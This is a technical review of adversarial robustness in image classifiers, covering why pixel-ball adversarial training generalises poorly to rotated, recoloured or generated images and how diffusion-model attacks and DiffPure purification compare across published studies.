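Pixel robustness helps mostly against attacks that, like pixel perturbations, adjust thousands of small details at once. It offers almost no protection when an attacker can choose only an angle, a shift or a hue.

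## Why does correctness near known images say so little about other images?

Local robustness guarantees nothing outside the ball, but that alone doesn't explain why training a network to be correct throughout thousands of small balls does so little for its accuracy on rotated, recoloured or generated images. An ordinary network has no guarantee anywhere and still classifies about 99% of new MNIST digits correctly.

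### How little the balls cover

In an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1, each greyscale pixel can vary over a range of at most 0.2 out of a possible 1. The ball around an MNIST digit therefore fills at most

$$0.2^{784} \approx 10^{-548}$$

of the space of 28 by 28 images. The balls around all 70,000 MNIST digits together fill less than $10^{-543}$.

Volume alone is weak evidence, however, because almost all images in that space are static, which has no true label and so can't be an unrestricted adversarial input. Ordinary test digits also lie outside the balls around the training images, since two drawings of a digit nearly always differ by more than 0.1 at some pixel, yet networks classify these digits well.

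Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider only images close to real ones. They treat the real images of each class as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A handwritten 7 can vary in slant, thickness and so on, but not in 784 independent ways, one for each pixel. To withstand perturbation attacks on every real image, a classifier has to be correct everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the manifold, a region called a tube. Adversarial training uses only images in the balls around the training images.

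The balls can cover every real image and still miss much of the tube. Suppose the real images form a straight line, with a training image every $\epsilon$ along it. The balls, measured in $\ell_2$, cover this line twice over. Midway between two training images, the tube's cross-section has radius $\epsilon$, but the balls reach only to $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 - (\epsilon/2)^2} = (\sqrt{3}/2)\epsilon \approx 0.87\epsilon$. If an image has two pixels, the balls cover 87% of that cross-section. With three pixels they cover 75%, and with 784 they cover a fraction $(\sqrt{3}/2)^{783}$, or about $10^{-49}$.

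*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proves a general theorem that, for a fixed number of training images, the share of the tube covered by the balls around them goes to 0 as the gap between the number of pixels and the dimension of the manifold grows. A classifier that behaved arbitrarily outside the balls would be easy to fool, but networks don't behave arbitrarily there. For example, Kolter and Wong's classifier has certificates at 94.2% of the MNIST test images, although it wasn't trained on the balls around those images.

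*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined the effect of coverage in real networks. It measured the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images, using a network's internal features instead of pixels. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, perturbation attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often on test images that were further from the training images.

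They then altered the test digits slightly. With pixel values running from −0.5 to 0.5, they replaced each digit $x$ with $\alpha x + \beta$, which lowers the contrast and turns the black background grey. Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with a limit of 0.3, still classified at least 98% of these digits correctly. But its resistance to perturbation attacks collapsed, even when Zhang and colleagues shrank the attacker's limit in proportion to the contrast.

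The table sorts their results by how bright an attacker can make the paper, on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't report this value, but it follows from their settings.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Attacker's limit | Brightest paper possible | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
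| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

During training, no attack could raise a black background above a pixel value of 0.3, and the network stops being robust at almost exactly that value. This is strong evidence that robustness depends on which images the training covered. It is not strong evidence that robustness depends on distance from the training set, because the altered digits are hardly any further from that set than the originals by Zhang and colleagues' own measure.

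Zhang and colleagues regard Song and colleagues' generated digits as further examples of such blind spots, and report very similar results for certified classifiers. However, the network still classifies the unperturbed grey digits correctly and lacks only robustness there, whereas it misclassifies the generated digits without any perturbation. Poor coverage alone doesn't explain those errors.

### Why a bigger ball is no solution

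A larger ball covers more images, but eventually some of them show something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trace this problem to the distance measure. They call a distance aligned with the oracle $o$ if every image of the same class is closer than every image of a different class:

$$o(x_1) = o(x) \ne o(x_2) \;\implies\; \mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).$$

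Pixel norms are a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can be a larger change in $\ell_2$ than turning a 4 into a 9.

No one can expect to find an aligned distance either, because finding one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With an aligned distance, a programmer could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example. By definition, the nearest example would always be of the right class, so the program would never make a mistake.

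With a misaligned distance, every radius $\epsilon$ has a drawback. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the distance from an image to the nearest image that shows something else. If $\epsilon$ is at most $\epsilon^*$, the ball leaves out some images that still show the same thing, and the classifier may get those wrong. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\epsilon^*$, the ball includes an image of another class, and a classifier robust throughout the ball must get that one wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call such a classifier excessively invariant, because its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes.

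To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers altered MNIST digits to change which digit people saw. For a given test digit, a program found the closest digit of a different class in the data, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit towards it within a fixed limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, 21% of the automated attempts and 26% of the hand-made ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

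These limits are much smaller than the $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.76 between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST. But an altered digit doesn't have to match a real one for people to read it differently. Fading one stroke to 60% and drawing another at 40% can be enough. Distances between images in a dataset therefore overstate how large a change is safe.

A certified classifier also fails on these images. It is proven to keep the correct label on 87% of MNIST test images under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that limit, it gave the original digit's label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 63% of them (60% according to the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the hand-made images. A classifier that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, because people changed their label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof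 is correct, but it rests on the false assumption that every image within the limit should keep the original label.

Excessive invariance also extends beyond the ball used in training. The table shows how often three MNIST networks agreed with people on the altered digits that people had relabelled. All three classify 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Training | About 26 pixels changed freely | All pixels changed by up to 0.3 | All pixels changed by up to 0.4 |
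|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The $\ell_\infty$ training never included large changes to a few pixels, yet it lowered agreement on those images by 24 points. The test is also fairer than most tests that use generators, because no classifier was used to make the images, so none had been selected to fool a robust network. The columns are based on only 55, 21 and 37 images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

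A network can learn to ignore changes that people notice and still do well on the MNIST test set because MNIST digits are so uniform. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect it, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training, it was harder to make networks robust at large limits. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than the undefended network did.

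How well this explanation applies beyond MNIST depends on the radius. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, and noise of the same size was imperceptible. But $\ell_2$ training on ImageNet typically uses a radius of about 3 to 5, which is far too small to replace a large object. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found that at least 7% of the balls of radius 8/255 contained images whose label had changed. That is enough to affect a comparison between the best networks, but not enough to explain why robust CIFAR-10 networks fail on most rotated images.

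### Cues that pixel changes cannot erase

Small changes to an image barely affect its count of bright pixels, but that count is a poor guide to what the image shows. The same can be true of a photograph's background.

In an invented example, a classifier receives two numbers for each picture. The first describes shape and is +1 for a duck and −1 for a hen. The second describes background and is +5 for water and −5 for land. In the training pictures, ducks are always on water and hens always on land. The classifier answers "duck" if its score is positive. An attacker may change each number by up to $\epsilon = 2$.

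| Score | Duck on water | The same, after the worst attack | Duck on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Background | 5 | 3 | −5 |
| Shape + background | 6 | 2 | −4 |

A classifier that uses only the shape gets every picture right unless someone attacks it, while one that uses only the background passes the robustness test but mistakes a duck on land for a hen. Adding the accuracy and robustness scores together doesn't solve this problem.

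No other rule would help either. A hen on water at (−1, 5) is exactly 2 away from the duck on water at (1, 5), so any classifier that is robust at the duck must classify this hen as a duck. The example is also a case of excessive invariance, because the ball is large enough to include a change of shape.

With $\epsilon$ below 1, a robust classifier could pass the test using the shape alone, but adversarial training may still produce one that uses the background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the correct answer, and spurious features, which are only correlated with it. The attacker adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the size of the error, where $\theta$ is the list of the model's weights. The norm $q$ is $\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$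 attack and $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values, for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Adversarial training keeps this term small.

Suppose a core and a spurious feature always take the same value. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, splitting the weight reduces the norm of the weights from 1 to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, so training moves weight onto the spurious feature. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, splitting doesn't help because the weights sum to 1 either way. But if the spurious feature is five times as large, like the water, a weight of 0.2 on it alone gives the same predictions, and the sum falls to 0.2. Moayeri and colleagues find that, even when the features are only partly correlated, training with $\ell_2$ attacks increases reliance on spurious features, while training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks does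 so only if those features are larger than the core ones.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained with $\ell_2$ attacks and ten with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random classes. When the backgrounds changed from same-class to random, a normal ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the one trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 5 lost 18.9%. In percentage points, nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks lost more than the normal ones, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks did. On Waterbirds, a similar test with land and water birds, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more than the normal ones.

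Adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. This was not the case on ImageNet-C, which blurs or corrupts the whole picture but keeps object and background together. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does harm specifically when the usual link between object and background breaks. The difference between the two datasets is consistent with that conclusion, but ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are better evidence because ObjectNet also changes the viewing angle, and therefore the visible shape.

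They also ran the reverse test, tinting CIFAR-10 training and test images slightly red or green depending on the class and training networks on them without attacks. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the better the networks did under perturbation attacks. A spurious cue can therefore raise robust accuracy on a test set that contains the same cue.

Reliance on broad cues would explain why adversarially trained networks resisted fine changes well and coarse ones badly in the layer-by-layer measurements with BigGAN. This explanation fits $\ell_2$ training much better than $\ell_\infty$ training, which increased reliance on backgrounds in only about half of the networks. MNIST digits have no backgrounds, so the failures on generated digits need another explanation.

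### Small steps in the latent code

Song and colleagues explain their attack by applying the linear argument for pixel changes to the latent code. They assume that the classifier's score $s$ is roughly linear in the code:

$$s(G(z, y)) \approx w_G \cdot z + b_G.$$

If the weights $w_G$ are about 1 in size and the attacker moves each of the code's $m$ numbers by $\epsilon$ in the right direction, the score changes by about $\epsilon m$. Because a code has many numbers, small changes to each can together change the answer.

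Song and colleagues assume a perfect generator, which produces a readable image of class $y$ from every code, and a classifier that is right at every starting code. The classifier can't be right at all of them if the score is linear everywhere, because a linear function of the code takes both positive and negative values unless it is constant. So the score can be linear only near each starting code.

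The effect of a step of $\epsilon$ also depends on how much the score varies from code to code. With $m = 100$ equal weights of size 1, a step of 0.1 in every number changes the score by 10. The score's standard deviation over random codes is $\sqrt{100}$, also 10, so the attacker can shift the score by one standard deviation. If the classifier gets 1% of random codes wrong, shifting all the others by that amount would raise the failure rate to only about 9%. Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 81% to 88% for the latent search on three adversarially trained MNIST networks, so linearity can't fully explain the failures.

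Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the assumption of linearity with a theorem. They consider a generator that can draw every class, with codes drawn from a normal distribution. If no class receives more than half of the images, the share of codes that lie within a distance $t$ of a code with a different answer is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-t^2/2}.$$

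For $t = 2$ this is 83%, even though a random code of 100 numbers typically has length 10. The result holds for every classifier, because in many dimensions most of a normal distribution's probability lies close to any boundary that divides it into large parts.

This doesn't yet show that classifiers make mistakes. The theorem also applies to people, whose answer changes when a 4 becomes a 9. The inequality behind it does say something about mistakes, however, once the requested class is fixed and every code gives a readable image of it. If the classifier is wrong on a share $p$ of the codes, the share within a distance $t$ of a mistake is at least

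$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + t\big),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal number lies below a certain value. With $p$ = 1%, at least 9% of codes are within 1 of a mistake, 37% within 2 and 75% within 3. For comparison, two random codes of 100 numbers are typically 14 apart. To keep 99% of codes more than 3 away from any mistake, a classifier could get at most about one code in 20 million wrong.

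The 9% matches the linear case because a step of 0.1 in each of 100 numbers has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues point out that linear boundaries in the latent space are the most robust kind possible, so Song and colleagues' assumption describes the best case for the defender. The much higher success rates that Wang and colleagues measured could come from curved boundaries, from steps longer than 0.1 (which the search penalizes but allows), or from images that no longer show the requested digit.

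In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) prove a similar relation on a simple artificial dataset. Any classifier's error rate limits the average distance to the nearest mistake, and the networks they trained came close to this limit. They conclude that vulnerability to small changes follows logically from the amount of ordinary test error.

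This explanation makes few assumptions and applies to both robust and ordinary classifiers. It predicts that pixel robustness will help little against latent attacks unless the classifier also makes extremely few mistakes on new images, and adversarial training usually makes such mistakes more common. But the explanation proves only that mistakes are nearby, not that an attacker can find them.

### Changes on and off the manifold

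Thickening a digit's strokes produces another digit that somebody might have written, so the image stays on the manifold of real images, whereas adding grey mottling moves it off. If a readable digit on the manifold fools a classifier, it could have appeared in the test set, so it is an ordinary test error that an attacker found by searching.

Fawzi and colleagues define a classifier's unconstrained robustness at an image as the size of the smallest pixel change that changes its output. In-distribution robustness is the size of the smallest such change that results in another image the generator can produce. Both use the same pixel norm, so in-distribution robustness can't be smaller than unconstrained robustness, because it allows fewer changes.

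A locally robust classifier therefore resists changes on the manifold that stay within $\epsilon$ in pixel distance. But useful changes of shape are rarely that small, and even shifting an image by one pixel changes it by far more than the usual $\epsilon$.

Robustness on the manifold is more useful to the defender. Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier $f$ with in-distribution robustness $r$ can be used to build another with unconstrained robustness of at least $r/2$. The new classifier replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, then applies $f$ to that image.

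Suppose a generated image $x$ has a perturbed copy $x'$ at distance $d$ that changes the new classifier's answer, and let $x^*$ be the generated image nearest to $x'$. Then $x^*$ is at most $d$ from $x'$, since $x$ is at distance $d$, so $x$ and $x^*$ are at most $2d$ apart. But $f$ gives them different answers, so they must be at least $r$ apart, and therefore $d \ge r/2$.

The theorem guarantees nothing about the unconstrained robustness of $f$ itself, which may be tiny. It also applies only to images the generator can produce, and finding the nearest such image is a hard search problem.

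Fawzi and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects each kind of robustness on CIFAR-10, using a GAN with codes of 100 numbers. The table shows how large a change is enough to alter the classifier's answer for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical length of an image or a code.

| Kind of change | Normal training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixels | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 10 |
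| On the manifold, measured in pixels | 0.0059 | 0.0083 | 1.4 |
| On the manifold, measured in the code | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 1.2 |

Adversarial training made the network ten times as robust to arbitrary pixel changes but only 1.2 times as robust to changes in the code. It also raised the error rate from 3.9% to 16.0%.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, offer a reason for the difference. They study two classes of normally distributed data that vary a lot in some directions, which stand for the manifold, and very little in others. Under attack, the best-fitting model treats the data as more spread out than they are. In a direction with true variance $\lambda$, it multiplies the variance by

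$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda} + \frac{1}{4}},$$

where a smaller $L$ means a stronger attack. With $L = 1$, a variance of 0.1 grows almost 14-fold, while a variance of 10 grows by only 19%. The classifier weights each direction by the difference between the classes divided by the variance. Adversarial training thus removes most of the weight from directions in which real images hardly vary, and leaves the others almost as they were.

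Their experiments agree with part of this theory. The table gives accuracy under pixel attacks and under attacks on a generator's latent code.

| Dataset and training | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, PGD on pixels | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST, PGD on latent codes | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD on pixels | 50.18% | 8.51% |
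| CIFAR-10, PGD on latent codes | 3.21% | 26.66% |

Each kind of training protects against its own attack and adds at most five percentage points of accuracy against the other. A network trained on both at once scored about 96% under each attack on MNIST, so the two goals don't conflict there. Nobody checked whether the images from the latent attacks still showed the original class, so the true accuracies may be higher.

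Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues fits the theory less well. They limited pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 to either the 500 directions in which the images vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. The theory predicts that an ordinary classifier is weakest in the directions of least variation, but the normally trained network kept 22% accuracy against attacks in those directions and 12% against attacks in the directions of greatest variation. Directions of high variance are only a rough approximation of the manifold, since moving a photograph far in one of these directions doesn't produce another realistic photograph.

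## Do today's robust classifiers withstand images made by diffusion models?

From 2023 on, researchers increasingly replaced the GAN in unrestricted attacks with a diffusion model. Most of the adversarially trained classifiers they tested failed on these images about as often as ordinary classifiers did. The clearest exception is a robust vision transformer that resisted one of the strongest attacks much better than ordinary networks did. Many published failure rates are probably too high, because few studies asked people what the images showed.

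### Steering the denoising steps

At each denoising step between pure noise $x_T$ and the finished image $x_0$, a diffusion model drawing a requested class $y$ estimates the noise in the current image $x_t$ twice, once with the label and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t).$$

A larger $w$ makes the image follow the label more closely. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, turn this process into an attack by adding a small push after every step:

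$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, with respect to the image, of the logarithm of the target classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong label. The strength of this guidance is set by $s$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise at that step. The label $y$ guides the image towards a mushroom, for example, while the gradient term makes the classifier more confident that it is a goldfish. After finishing the image, the attack shifts the starting noise in the direction that would have raised this confidence and generates the image again. On ImageNet, it makes up to five passes of 200 steps each.

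A GAN turns its code into an image in one step, and a small change to the code can alter the whole image, including what it shows. An attack on a diffusion model instead makes many small changes during generation, and each later step can repair some of the damage. Diffusion models also produce better ImageNet images before any attack. Dai and colleagues found that attacking an ordinary ResNet50 lowered the Inception Score of BigGAN's images by 48% and that of the diffusion model's by only 10%. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), another common measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, worsened by 31% for both.

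### Attacks with full access to a robust classifier

AdvDiff generates its images from scratch. The table gives the percentage of each attack's images that fooled each network when the attacker could use that network's gradients. The pixel attack is PGD on MNIST and AutoAttack on ImageNet. The GAN column shows Song and colleagues' latent search, run with BigGAN on ImageNet.

| Network | Pixel attack | GAN latent search | AdvDiff |
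|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ResNet18, normal training | 99.3 | 85.6 | 92.1 |
| MNIST ResNet18, adversarial training | 20.8 | 75.1 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, normal training | 95.1 | 96.8 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, adversarial training | 56.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet WideResNet50, normal training | 94.9 | 96.5 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet WideResNet50, adversarial training | 55.4 | 78.4 | 90.6 |

Adversarial training lowered AdvDiff's success rate by only 6 to 9 points, and the robust networks still failed on nearly all the images.

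Dai and colleagues don't state the perturbation limit used to train the robust networks, and the MNIST network was not very robust. It classified 95.2% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for the normal network. PGD fooled this network twice as often as it fooled Madry and colleagues' MNIST network in Song and colleagues' tests.

They do not report ordinary accuracy for the ImageNet networks, so some of AdvDiff's 92.4% success rate against the robust ResNet50 could come from ordinary errors. AutoAttack, which started from the same diffusion model's unaltered images and changed pixels by up to 8/255, succeeded on 56.2%. That figure presumably includes images the network already got wrong. AdvDiff's rate is therefore about 36 points higher than ordinary errors and pixel changes of that size can explain.

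Some of those 36 points may come from images that actually show the wrong class. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue that steering a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier mostly produces a realistic picture of the requested class with a nearly invisible perturbation on top. AdvDiff's images of this kind fit that description, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on SSIM, a standard similarity measure.

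Small perturbations don't change a robust classifier's prediction, so steering an image towards another class has to change something visible. The standard tool for making a diffusion model draw a chosen class is a classifier trained on noisy images, which Collins and colleagues describe as a form of adversarial training. Steering an image of a mushroom towards "goldfish" with a robust classifier might therefore produce a picture of a goldfish.

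Only people can confirm that the images still show what was requested, and Dai and colleagues asked them only about MNIST. Twenty participants looked at 50 digits from each attack and marked those that no longer showed the requested digit. They marked 10.2% of AdvDiff's digits and 42.5% of the GAN search's. If the same shares apply to the robust ResNet18, AdvDiff's success rate falls from 86.5% to about 78%, and the GAN search's from 75.1% to about 43%. The correction for a robust target could be larger, as it was for the certified classifier in Dunn and colleagues' human study.

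### Images made from scratch and transferred

An attacker without access to the target can make images that fool another classifier, called the surrogate, and hope they also fool the target. Small perturbations made against an ordinary classifier transfer poorly, so Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to avoid them. NatADiff gives the surrogate several altered copies of the picture, which cancels out much of the pixel-level signal. It also steers the diffusion model partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger", so that the picture of a tiger takes on some features of toilet paper.

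When the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 and the wrong label was chosen at random, NatADiff fooled the surrogate 96.9% of the time. It fooled adversarially trained networks about as often as normal networks that weren't the surrogate. The rates were 55.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet and 58.9% for an adversarially trained Inception network, compared with 60.1% for a normal Inception-v3 and 56.5% for a normal ResNet-152.

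The paper's baseline makes these failures look more dramatic than they are. The paper reports errors of 3.0% and 5.8% for the two robust networks without an attack, but those figures are for photographs. A diffusion model sometimes draws the wrong thing, such as a building crane when the label means the bird. In a small test with 50 images per setting, Collins and colleagues reduced the surrogate's influence to a tenth of its highest setting. The robust networks still misclassified 28% to 38% of the images, although the prompt with both classes remained active. Much of the 55% to 59% may therefore have little to do with steering by the surrogate.

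Raising the strength of the second prompt from 0 to 0.5 increased the adversarially trained ResNet's failure rate from 48.7% to 68.0%, but at high settings some pictures contained both objects and others only the wrong one. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 for their main tests after inspecting images by hand. In another version of the attack, the wrong label is the class with the most similar name, which raises the robust networks' failure rates to 65% or more. The two classes are often breeds of dog, and most people couldn't confirm the correct label either.

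### Edits of photographs

Other attacks start from a real photograph, whose label is known. ACA, the content-based attack that Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the diffusion process backwards to find noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph. It then alters this noise until the regenerated image fools a surrogate classifier.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* that even slight changes to the noise can alter the whole scene. Their attack, APA, first fine-tunes the diffusion model on the one photograph so that the model keeps redrawing it faithfully, then searches for a change that fools the surrogate.

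*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also alters an intermediate stage of the redrawing, but only its low-frequency part. It uses a reversible version of the diffusion process, which recomputes earlier stages instead of storing them. This cuts peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and makes it practical to search through many denoising steps.

Several of these studies tested the same two models, a normally trained Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained one. The table shows the percentage of transferred images that each model misclassified.

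| Attack | Reported by | Normal Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (pixels) | Dai and colleagues | 38.6 | 14.6 |
| PGD (pixels) | Collins and colleagues | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| DI-FGSM (pixels) | Pan and colleagues | 38.3 | 31.7 |
| DiffAttack (edit) | Pan and colleagues | 55.6 | 48.5 |
| ACA (edit) | Pan and colleagues | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| IDATA (edit) | Pan and colleagues | 60.6 | 64.4 |
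| NatADiff (from scratch) | Collins and colleagues | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| AdvDiff, any wrong label (from scratch) | Dai and colleagues | 42.7 | 60.1 |

Adversarial training helped against all three pixel attacks and against DiffAttack, which keeps its edits close to the photograph. It made little difference against ACA, IDATA and NatADiff, and the robust network did clearly worse against AdvDiff.

However, this Inception network is a poor stand-in for today's robust classifiers. It dates from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences and was trained on one-step attacks instead of PGD. Three related networks that often appear in these comparisons were also trained on perturbations made against other, fixed networks. This training mainly protects against transferred perturbations and doesn't make a network locally robust.

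*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) falls between the two kinds of attack. It steers the denoising much as AdvDiff does, but can also copy in the parts of a reference photograph that matter most to the classifier, leaving the rest free to change. Images made against a normal Inception-v3 fooled it 93.4% of the time and fooled the adversarially trained Inception 57.6% of the time. Nine other normal networks failed on 39% to 73% of the images, so the adversarially trained network was in the middle of their range.

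Huang and Tang also tested a classifier with randomised smoothing, a certified defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. It misclassified 73.8% of ScoreAdv's images and 36.7% of PGD images made against the same Inception-v3. Transferred pixel perturbations should have little effect on a smoothed classifier, so much of the 36.7% is probably ordinary error caused by the noise, but the error rate on ScoreAdv's images was still twice as high.

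Reported success rates for these attacks vary widely between studies. Huang and Tang report that AdvDiff fooled the adversarially trained Inception 56.1% of the time, while Dai and colleagues, who developed AdvDiff, measured 19.4% for its standard version. For NatADiff images transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, Huang and Tang report 18.7% and Collins and colleagues report at least 60.1%. The studies must differ in their surrogates, settings or ways of counting a success, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

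### A stronger robust target

Jiang and colleagues included a more informative target, an adversarially trained vision transformer called ViT-B-CvSt. They made the images against a normal ViT-B. The attacker had full access to the normal ViT-B, so it can't serve as the comparison for those images. However, they also measured how often it failed on images made against three other networks. The table compares the two transformers, which have nearly the same error on the original photographs.

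| Attack on photographs | Normal ViT-B, images from three other surrogates | Robust ViT-B-CvSt, images from normal ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | 34–39% | 38.9% |
| ColorFool (colour) | 14–24% | 31.2% |
| NCF (colour) | 36–39% | 35.8% |
| DiffPGD (pixel perturbation, then redrawn by diffusion) | 29–30% | 19.7% |
| ACA | 49–53% | 51.1% |
| APA, stronger version | 59–76% | 42.1% |

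The robust transformer did about as well as the normal one against ACA and two of the colour attacks, and worse against ColorFool. It did much better against DiffPGD and APA. The comparison is slightly unfair to the robust transformer, because images made against a network of the same basic design probably transfer more easily.

APA's two versions suggest why the robust network resisted it. The stronger version computes the surrogate's gradient exactly through all the denoising steps, while the weaker one approximates it. Using the exact gradient raised average success on nine normal networks from 66.2% to 74.8% but lowered it on the robust transformer from 45.6% to 42.1%. The extra success seems to come from details that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. ACA changes the structure of the scene more, and adversarial training gives little protection against that.

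A normal network can have the opposite weaknesses. Swin-B, a transformer of a different design, failed on only 9% to 20% of the recoloured photographs but on 73.4% of the images from the stronger version of APA. This evidence covers one robust network in one study, but it agrees with the earlier results for colour shifts and attacks on fine detail.

### Purifying the image first

Defenders can also use diffusion models. DiffPure, a defence by Weili Nie and colleagues, adds a moderate amount of noise to each incoming image, which drowns out small perturbations. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without this step. Where a study reports only the reduction, the last column gives the original rate minus that reduction.

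| Attack | Reported by | Classifier | Without DiffPure | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (pixels) | Dai and colleagues | ResNet50 | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| AdvDiff | Dai and colleagues | ResNet50 | 99.8% | 41.6% |
| AdvDiff, any wrong label | Dai and colleagues | ResNet50 | 99.5% | 75.2% |
| PGD (pixels) | Huang and Tang | Inception-v3 | 94.2% | 43.0% |
| ScoreAdv | Huang and Tang | Inception-v3 | 93.4% | 74.7% |
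| DI-FGSM (pixels) | Pan and colleagues | Mixer-B | 100% | 47.6% |
| ACA | Pan and colleagues | Mixer-B | 92.5% | 76.7% |
| IDATA | Pan and colleagues | Mixer-B | 96.4% | 89.6% |

Purification at least halves the success rate of pixel attacks but reduces that of most diffusion attacks much less. The standard version of AdvDiff is the exception, which supports Collins and colleagues' view that its images contain mostly a small perturbation. IDATA loses the least, as expected of an attack that changes only broad shapes and shading. Noise hides fine detail first, so a diffusion model that cleans up the picture is unlikely to undo a plausible change to its overall structure.

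These attackers targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier. An attacker who searched for images that still fool the classifier after purification could probably do better, as adaptive attacks on other defences have.

Purification can even increase a classifier's error. When Jiang and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of one of the adversarially trained Inception networks, the network's error rose from 6.8% to 15.4% on unaltered photographs, from 25.7% to 39.8% under Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift, and from 59.8% to 63.7% against ACA.

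### Quality scores in place of people

For edited photographs, most of these comparisons use automatic scores to show that the picture still looks right. The most common score, LPIPS, uses a neural network's internal features to measure how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning no difference. IDATA's edits average about 0.13 and ACA's about 0.38. When the score is low, the label is probably still correct, but even a small change to a bird's markings may turn it into another species.

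ACA's higher score leaves more doubt. *SCA* (2024) observes that edits made with text-to-image models often depart a long way from the original's meaning.

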